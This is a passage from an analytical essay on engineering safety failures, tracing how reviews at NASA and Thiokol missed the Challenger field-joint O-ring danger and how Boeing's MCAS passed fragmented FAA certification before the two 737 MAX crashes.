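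Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol. Full-scale motors had fired on the test stand without leaking, and the managers gave these results more weight than the water tests. They also doubted their own staff's expertise, since Marshall was known for its work on liquid-fuelled rockets. *Power to Explore* quotes the recollection of William Lucas, Marshall's director: "We did not consider ourselves expert in what Thiokol was doing". Marshall was supposed to review Thiokol's design, but its managers relied on Thiokol to interpret the evidence. Ray's group did have the relevant expertise, and its concerns about rotation proved correct.

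In 1980, before the first flight, NASA set up a committee to judge whether the entire shuttle was fit to fly. Its members, who were outside the dispute, noticed several of the interactions. They pointed out that the leak check moved the primary ring in the wrong direction, that the effect of the putty was uncertain, and that earlier analysis had left out some of the ways the joint could open. They asked for full-scale tests, including firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90°F.

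NASA answered that tests completed or under way were enough, and the committee accepted this in September 1980. The booster programme did not carry out the full set of tests before the first flight. The committee had asked good questions six years before the accident, but it let the people responsible for the joint judge their own answers.

### Criticality 1R, Criticality 1 and the waiver

NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It marked parts with a backup Criticality 1R and parts without one Criticality 1. NASA added the field joint to the list in November 1980 as 1R because the joint had a second O-ring. But according to the same entry, joint rotation made this ring lose its compression once the pressure reached about 40 per cent of its maximum, and nobody knew whether the ring would seal after that. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time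 of the accident, told the Commission that he would have read that description as Criticality 1.

Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup ring, and in December they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1. NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the shuttle's sixth flight. He told the Rogers Commission that he had relied on the 1980 committee's review, and that people in the programme thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". The committee, however, had accepted NASA's own assurances about the joint.

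The new rating had little effect on how people thought about the joint. Mulloy and other managers still believed that the backup ring would work unless the parts fit together as badly as their tolerances allowed. Thiokol's paperwork still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

The engineers' analysis of the backup ring also left out how temperature affected the rubber. In 1982 and 1983 they judged the ring by comparing how far the joint opened with how tightly the metal squeezed the ring. Thiokol did not test the effect of temperature until 1985, four years after the shuttle first flew. Its engineers pulled metal plates away from a squeezed ring at about the speed the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

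### What reached headquarters

Before each flight, NASA reviewed the shuttle at four levels. Contractors certified their own hardware at Level IV. Project managers at Marshall and other centres examined it at Level III and reported to the programme manager in Houston at Level II. Headquarters held the final review, Level I, about two weeks before launch. Each higher level combined reports from more projects, so there was less time to explain each one.

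On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, although nobody had expected the gas to touch the rings. This was the deepest damage inspectors found on a field joint before Challenger. Marshall notified headquarters but did not raise the damage at the Level I review for the next flight.

The original standard was no erosion. When damage became frequent in 1984, Marshall did raise it, along with a reason for accepting it. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, a margin of about 5 per cent. Thiokol later showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, and Mulloy cited this to the Commission as a much wider margin.

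In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot got past the primary ring in two field joints. Mulloy asked Thiokol for a full account. Its engineers wrote that low temperature had increased the chance of such leaks, but concluded that the risk was acceptable. By the time the 18-page briefing reached Level I, it had shrunk to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart included "redundancy" among the reasons for flying, although headquarters had waived the redundancy requirement almost two years earlier because the joint wasn't redundant.

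That April a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, more than twice the maximum in Thiokol's latest model. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until the problem was resolved, and then waived it for every later flight. Marshall did not tell Levels I and II about the constraint or the waivers. Engineers blamed the failure on a leak check at 100 psi that had missed a bad ring, so they raised the pressure for nozzle joints to 200 psi.

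Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on 19 August 1985. They described the damage on earlier flights and named the lack of a good backup in the field joint as the most critical problem. They still advised that it was safe to fly, provided that every joint was leak-checked at 200 psi. The Rogers Commission concluded that the briefing gave headquarters enough information to require a repair before the next flight. The briefing's main omission was temperature. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence explaining that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse.

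A change in the reporting rules also kept Level II from learning about the joint. In 1983 the Houston office stopped asking for reports on hardware that belonged to Marshall alone, such as the field joint, and asked only about hardware at the interfaces where the two centres shared responsibility. Marshall was still supposed to report Criticality 1 items.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference that evening with Marshall's managers, some in Alabama and some at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

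Marshall's managers challenged this. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the seals, argued that the soot after the 53°F flight had been far worse than any before. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not.

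Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that the managers were no longer listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour, Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Lund later told the Rogers Commission how the burden of proof had shifted: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

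Nobody told the people who would decide on the launch about the concerns over the O-rings. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, had suggested alerting Aldrich at Level II, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night to say that bad weather would delay the ships sent to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the rings. After the accident, Mulloy still maintained that the seals had been "a Level III issue" that Level III had resolved. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F recommendation.

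### The flights left off the plot

The engineers and managers had argued about temperature by comparing flights on which a field joint had suffered damage. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and they show no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission drew the plot twice, once with only those seven flights and once with the undamaged flights added. All of the undamaged flights had launched with joints at 66°F or warmer. The Commission's table of flights gives these totals, leaving out the flight whose boosters sank:

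| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Damage to a field joint | Damage to a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 5 |

All four flights at 63°F or below had damage to a field joint, compared with three of the nineteen warmer flights. If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among the 23, they would have included all four of the coldest about one time in 250. This is much better evidence than the comparison of leak-check pressures, and the data were already in Thiokol's and Marshall's files. The Commission found that neither organisation had made the temperature comparison.

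The pattern is easier to miss if nozzle joints are counted too. Ten of the nineteen warmer flights then had damage, and chance alone would put damage on all four of the coldest flights about one time in nine. Mulloy told the Commission that he could find no correlation between damage and temperature. The field joints did show one, but seeing it required separating the two kinds of joint and including the undamaged flights. This took no other specialty. Statistics could not make up for the lack of any earlier flight below 53°F, and Challenger's joint was some 25 degrees colder than that.

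### Who was to blame, and for what

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed and thought the people in charge would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for a tendency to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

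The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work, put less weight on poor communication than the Commission had, and thought NASA and Thiokol had made bad technical decisions for years. *Power to Explore* also disputes the Commission's emphasis, but it defends the managers, arguing that they had studied the joint, honestly believed it was safe, and told headquarters so. That account relies heavily on the managers' own recollections, though the paperwork supports much of it. Better communication would have passed on the managers' confidence along with the data, and headquarters had already accepted their reasoning in August 1985.

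The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known alternative in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. Her term *normalization of deviance* describes how people gradually accept a departure from the standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. When gas first burned a ring, engineers investigated, found a cause in the putty, calculated a margin and declared the risk acceptable. The next burn fell within their experience. By late 1985 Mulloy no longer counted expected damage as an anomaly, so he reported "No 61-B Flight Anomalies" to headquarters after a flight that had burned the rings in both nozzle joints.

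Vaughan's second term, structural secrecy, describes how division of labour and reporting lines keep knowledge from those who need it without anyone hiding it. The readiness reviews fit this description well. An official at Level I who saw one line about "acceptable" erosion had no way to know about the 18 pages behind it, and the manager who wrote that line was doing what the review required. Vaughan's account also explains why so many people, including several who had worried about the joint, agreed to one flight after another, which remains puzzling in the Commission's account.

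It explains the last six months less well. Whatever the motive, deleting the sentence about cold from the August briefing withheld information from people who could have used it. On the night before the launch, Reinartz considered telling Level II and decided not to. He and Mulloy then spoke to Aldrich about something else. The reporting rules may have permitted them to keep silent, but did not require it.

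Perrow, who did not count Challenger as a system accident, made a similar objection in his 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents*. He saw the launch decision as an exercise of power, in which managers overrode engineers who had plainly told them not to launch, and he thought Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured this. The teleconference supports Perrow's reading, since Boisjoly and Thompson had not come to regard a launch at 26°F as normal. Vaughan's reading fits the earlier flights better, because the same engineers had then advised that the damage was acceptable and no manager had to overrule them.

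### A danger inside one project

The harm did come from an interaction, but the reviews were not sound, and the same people were responsible for all the interacting parts. Thiokol designed the case, the rings, the putty and the leak check, and Mulloy's office at Marshall oversaw all of them. Joint rotation had appeared in test results since 1977. Thiokol's engineers suspected by 1984 that a higher leak-check pressure increased the damage, and by 1985 they had measured the effect of cold. The people responsible for the joint had most of the knowledge they needed, but they judged it badly by the ordinary standards of their own field.

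Within that field, a narrower gap separated the people who designed the metal from the people who understood the seals. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who had trained in hydraulics, told the Rogers Commission that hydraulics engineers normally control the shape of the structure around a seal so that the seal works. In his experience, the whole solid-rocket industry worked differently. This helps explain why engineers spent years measuring how far the joint opened before they measured how fast the rubber could follow it.

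The temperature limits also had a gap, because the specification covered the fuel and the launch rules set no limit for the joint. During Thiokol's private discussion, its representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, argued that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool overnight while the joints around it froze.

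The crew that inspected the pad for ice on the morning of the launch also had relevant information. They used an infrared thermometer to measure the surface temperature of the boosters, and got about 25°F on the left one and 8°F near the base of the right one. They did not report the readings, because they were there to check for ice and the launch rules set no limit for a booster's surface temperature. A report might have prompted someone at Level I or II to ask about the seals. Mulloy and Thiokol would have learned little from it, since they had argued the night before over a forecast that was nearly as cold.

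## The Boeing 737 MAX: how MCAS was certified

The parts that combined to cause two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had several different reviewers, unlike the parts of Challenger's joint. In each crash, a sensor near the nose gave a false reading, flight-control software responded by pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to work out the cause while several alarms went off. The first aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

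The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. After the second crash, it asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification process. The team, known as the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

### Why Boeing added MCAS

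Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report traces MCAS to competition with Airbus, which in 2011 was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. But the 737 dates from 1967 and sits low. The previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. To make room, Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher.

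The 737 MAX's new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. The FAA requires manufacturers to test a steep, fast turn. In that turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken when it should have changed smoothly.

Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose from moment to moment by using the column to move the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. The stabilizer normally moves only to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS instead moved it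 to change how heavy the column felt. The JATR considered this a new use of a control surface that the regulations had never accounted for, and thought a closer look would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle fell. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

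### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when the aircraft was flying at high speed and exceeding a g-force that airliners rarely reach, so a false angle-of-attack reading in ordinary flight would not have been enough to trigger it.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Control surfaces have less effect at lower speeds, so Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. MCAS also had to work without extra g-force, so Boeing removed the condition that would have blocked it in ordinary flight.

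The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. Such sensors can be hit by birds or airport equipment. The House committee's staff cite CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, with limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column. Boeing's engineers told the JATR that they had not seen MCAS as new or novel on the MAX, partly because the tanker already had it.

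### What one false reading did to the crew

Several systems on the MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensor. A high reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers also used the angle of attack to correct their measurements of airspeed and altitude. A single faulty sensor could therefore set off a false stall warning and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's before MCAS activated.

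The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out the sequence of events from the flight recorders. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed, a mechanic had installed the left sensor the day before the crash, and it read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the first flight after the installation, the stick shaker ran continuously from take-off, and MCAS lowered the nose once the flaps were retracted. The crew flipped two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the House committee's staff, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised what was happening. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts, but not that the crew had needed the switches.

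The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. They had the same false stall warning and disagreement between instruments. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. They extended the flaps for nearly two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

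The FAA responded with an emergency directive telling pilots to treat such an event as a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches. The directive did not mention MCAS. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, four months later, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees more than the right. The crew used the switches after two nose-down inputs from MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

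With the motor disconnected, the crew could restore the trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The JATR pointed out that this takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force. About half a minute before impact, the crew seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and recorders show two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft dived into the ground with 157 people aboard.

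### Who reviewed what

The FAA appoints qualified people inside a manufacturer to approve some of the work on a new aircraft on its behalf. US law allows this, and most other countries do something similar. At Boeing, the appointed engineers belonged to a delegated organisation of about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

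| Reviewer | Task | What happened with MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's design teams | Design each system and assess its safety | Did not update the safety assessment after the low-speed change |
| Boeing's delegated engineers | Approve Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf | Took over approval of both safety analyses that covered MCAS |
| FAA's Boeing oversight office | Supervise the delegated engineers and check the work the FAA kept | Received the details in fragments and handed over the safety analyses |
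| FAA's Flight Standardization Board | Decide what training pilots need | Did not fully know what MCAS did |
| FAA's human-factors specialists | Judge whether crews can use the equipment safely | Had very few staff, and nobody identified MCAS as needing their attention |

The JATR did not object to delegation as long as the FAA knew enough to supervise it. The FAA initially delegated about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016, according to the House committee's staff, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans, or 87 per cent. The FAA had kept the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, one for the stabilizer and one for the autopilot system, but it delegated the first in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

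Boeing had written many of its certification documents by revising those of the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Some, including certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment, still described the high-speed version after Boeing had extended it. A functional hazard assessment lists the ways an aircraft function can fail and rates how serious each failure would be. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's assessment, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the ratings stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

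Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the change many times, and that FAA staff had seen the extended MCAS working in test flights. This may well be true, and the JATR agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but it found that the information had gone to disconnected groups. Anyone who watched MCAS lower the nose in a planned test would not have learned from this that it depended on one sensor, and the JATR concluded that the certification documents would not have made this clear to the FAA's technical staff either.

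The board that decided on pilot training belonged to a different part of the FAA. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the two most senior managers of the MAX programme approved the redesign of MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding Boeing's customers, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

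The JATR itself lacked maintenance expertise, so it could not reach a conclusion when the FAA asked it to consider whether the rules on training mechanics were adequate. This was a serious omission, because the faulty Lion Air sensor was a refurbished part and there were doubts about its installation. Indonesian investigators rejected the mechanic's photographs of the work, which showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. The JATR did notice that the rule requiring designers to allow for pilots' mistakes has no equivalent for mechanics' mistakes.

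### The sensor that nobody had to review

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. Under the FAA's rule for changed aircraft, a manufacturer can update an approved design without certifying all of it again, and reviewers need only examine each change and the areas it affects. The JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The rule worked well enough for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or the way systems work together.

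The review covered changes to the aircraft and the areas those changes affected. This left out the angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had carried over from the previous model and which worked the same way with MCAS, even though a false reading could now move the stabilizer. The JATR recommended extending the review to "areas affecting a change". A bad sensor could already give the crew false warnings to sort out, and with MCAS it could also push the aircraft towards the ground while they did so. Boeing had kept its old assumptions about how crews would handle a bad sensor and did not test them again with MCAS included.

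Boeing had a procedure for finding dangers of this kind, an internal analysis of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, its engineers analysed only what they considered the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. They had already rated this case catastrophic, so they saw no need to revise the analysis when they added MCAS. They never separately examined the case in which one sensor gives a false reading while the other works normally, which is what happened in both crashes.

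When FAA staff considered pilot training, they raised the concern that the many small differences between the MAX and its predecessor might together require more training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that the FAA had never asked it to assess cumulative effects for its earlier derivatives, and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, two months before Boeing redesigned MCAS.

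### The four-second pilot

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four grades. This meant that a failure might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and at this grade Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

The rating depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. FAA requirements and guidance allowed all four assumptions.

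Boeing tested the rating in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that would make MCAS do this, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no messages about airspeed or altitude. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever triggered it. The NTSB concluded that neither this test nor the safety assessment had considered how the combined alerts might affect a crew. On the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before them, the pilots responded in three different ways, and none matched the assumptions. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in a statement from the board that there was a gap between what the certification had assumed and what these crews faced.

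The JATR examined how quickly pilots were assumed to react. FAA guidance often allowed one second to recognise a failure and three more to respond. Test pilots used these figures to decide how long to wait before correcting a failure they knew was coming, but manufacturers had come to use them to predict how airline pilots would behave. The JATR found no studies to support the figures, and traced the three-second assumption to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

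MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. But the redesigned MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees, which takes 9.3 seconds, close to the nine and ten seconds that the flight recorders captured. At the same rate, the original version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees and stopped in 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to do anything, so a slow reaction would have made little difference. After the redesign, the size of the upset depended on how fast the pilot reacted.

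Another test used too small a stabilizer movement. Boeing had to show that pilots could control the aircraft when it was out of trim, and did so at 0.6 degrees, the distance the ordinary electric trim would move the stabilizer in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. At the rate MCAS used, the stabilizer would have moved 0.81 degrees in that time. One full MCAS activation moved it three times as far as that, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot had intervened. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the column became too heavy to move.

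Boeing rated unintended activation higher, as "hazardous", in the rarer conditions of steep turns. The chance of a hazardous failure must be no more than one in ten million. Boeing put the chance of the aircraft being in those conditions at one in a thousand, so the system itself could have a failure chance as high as one in ten thousand. The JATR said that this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help choose which cases to test in flight.

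### What Boeing's own engineers asked

Engineers at Boeing raised most of these problems before the aircraft entered service. In 2012 two test pilots practised stopping a runaway stabilizer in a simulated steep turn. One reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

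Boeing kept the lower rating but recorded the slow reaction in six internal papers between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its delegated engineers prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these papers. The House committee's staff found no sign that any of these engineers told the FAA. The test showed that a trained pilot could react too late even without the other alarms, but it involved only one slow pilot in an unusual manoeuvre, so it could not show how often airline crews would react too late.

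In December 2015 a delegated engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed, and the same engineer asked for a formal investigation. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third thought the repeated activation was not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

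At a meeting on 22 June 2016, the group decided that no redesign was needed. According to the minutes, a false high reading could make MCAS move the stabilizer. Other systems, such as the stick shaker, would react to the same failure, and MCAS was "small in comparison". The group had therefore noticed that the alarms and the nose-down trim would occur together, but treated the alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques. They considered repeated activation no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilot would restore the trim each time.

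### Commercial pressure and what Boeing disclosed

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee's staff that this was a design objective. In May 2013 he had listed the effects of MCAS among the risks to that objective. The same month, Boeing employees discussed dropping the name MCAS because, according to the minutes of their meeting, stressing that MCAS was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. One of Boeing's delegated engineers, who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

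Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS repeatedly, by name, and had described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing did not hide MCAS's existence and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. They could not determine whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone when it removed MCAS from the training materials and did not share the simulator result. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training board about MCAS.

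The minutes are strong evidence of motive, because Boeing employees wrote them years before anyone had reason to assign blame. They are weaker evidence about the single sensor. The employees at that meeting wanted to avoid extra scrutiny and training, but there is no sign that they knew the design was dangerous. The majority party's staff wrote the report, and their language is often harsher than their evidence supports. But their account of the certification closely matches that of the JATR, which had members from ten governments or groups of governments and no stake in American politics.

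The JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who had delegated authority to approve the work. Boeing's procedures required these engineers to try to resolve any difficulty inside the company before taking it to the FAA's specialists. They could ask the FAA technical questions about its documented methods, but had to submit a summary of the conversation afterwards.

### Whether each review was sound

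Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. In an unfinished review after the Lion Air crash, an FAA office found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no "noncompliances". If that account were complete, the MAX would be a clear example of separate reviews that each passed while the danger lay between them.

MCAS's reliance on a single sensor counts against this. Protecting a flight-control function from the failure of one part is basic work for the engineers who design such functions, and they needed no other specialty to see the risk. FAA guidance described how to do it, and Boeing had done it on the tanker. Boeing instructed its designers to remove a hazard or protect against it before relying on pilots to deal with it, but the JATR found that they had not followed these instructions for MCAS.

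Boeing could answer that a failure rated "major" did not require a second sensor. The fault would then lie in the rating, which depended on the assumptions about pilots. The flight-control engineers had taken these assumptions from FAA guidance, which had no research behind it. Each group could say that it had used an approved figure from somebody else. Human-factors specialists were best able to question the figure, but nobody had asked them to look at MCAS. The danger therefore lay partly between specialties. Even so, whoever gives a safety rating has an ordinary duty to check the assumptions behind it, and Boeing had a test result in its files that contradicted an assumption about pilots.

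Keeping a safety assessment up to date with the design requires no knowledge of any other field, but the JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software from the low-speed change onward. The NTSB reports that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator after the redesign, and that they left the ratings unchanged. Boeing therefore did some checking, but did not record it where another reviewer could examine it.

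The harm came from an interaction between MCAS and a false angle-of-attack reading. The JATR had no concerns about how the high-speed version of MCAS worked in normal operation, and a false reading does not by itself move the stabilizer. Together they were deadly, and the danger was greater because the same reading set off alarms that distracted the crew. Perrow's definition of a system accident fits poorly, since it requires several failures and only one sensor had to fail. Leveson's fits better because the software met its detailed specification, although it did not meet Boeing's broader requirement that MCAS should not interfere with the pilots' control of the aircraft.

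Several people at Boeing could have acted as an integrating reviewer. The company relied on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how systems worked together, but the JATR doubted that such fragmented documents gave them good enough information. Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS but later told House committee staff that he had not known it used a single sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced a catastrophic result in the simulator. The group that met in June 2016 knew about the interaction but misjudged it. MCAS had no record of uneventful airline flights yet, so normalization of deviance does not explain their confidence.

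The clearest gap was within the FAA, between its training board and its engineers. The board had not heard of the redesign, so it had no reason to ask about it, and the engineers had no say in what the pilots' manual contained. The JATR noted that the pilots who work on certification may not know enough about airline operations, while those who evaluate operations may not know enough about certification. Boeing's plan to play down MCAS made the gap worse, but the board and the engineers could have missed the problem even without it.

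### Reforms since 2020

In its preliminary summary of the MAX review, published in August 2020, the FAA listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation first among the safety issues. That November it let the aircraft fly again with revised software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It can act only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried to avoid. These changes repaired MCAS, but the certification process that had approved it needed separate reforms.

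Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, and must also give this information to the people who decide on training. The FAA may not delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour. The act also gives the FAA a say in who becomes a delegated engineer at Boeing, and directs it to revise the rule for changed aircraft so that reviewers consider the whole aircraft. These provisions closely match the failures in the MCAS case. However, the duty to disclose still depends on the manufacturer recognising which systems are critical, and in 2016 Boeing's engineers had not recognised that MCAS was.

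The act required modern crew-alerting systems on newly certified aircraft, with a deadline at the end of 2022. Such a system helps pilots tell which of several alarms matters most, a need the NTSB had identified in 2019. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX fleet, along with a way to silence a false stall warning. Boeing has three years from the certification of the largest version, the MAX 10, to fit these to older aircraft.

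In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule on system safety assessments. A working group had recommended most of it in about 2001, and the JATR, which called the guidance still in use "geriatric", had urged the FAA to hurry. The rule applies one set of criteria to flight controls, engines and other systems. It forbids designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, and limits hidden failures that would become catastrophic if one more failure occurred. Manufacturers must meet the rule when they apply to certify new designs, so it does not reopen the approval of aircraft already flying.

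The new rule might not have caught the problem with MCAS, because its ban on single failures applies only to failures that engineers have rated catastrophic, and Boeing had rated the MCAS failure "major". The 2020 act's provision on human behaviour would have been more useful, because it requires the FAA to check the assumption that produced the rating.

The act also set up a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated organisation. The panel reported in February 2024 and made 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff. Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated engineers, which made interference less likely, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate against them. It also found that, nearly five years after the second crash, Boeing still gave too little weight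 to human factors and to pilots' advice.

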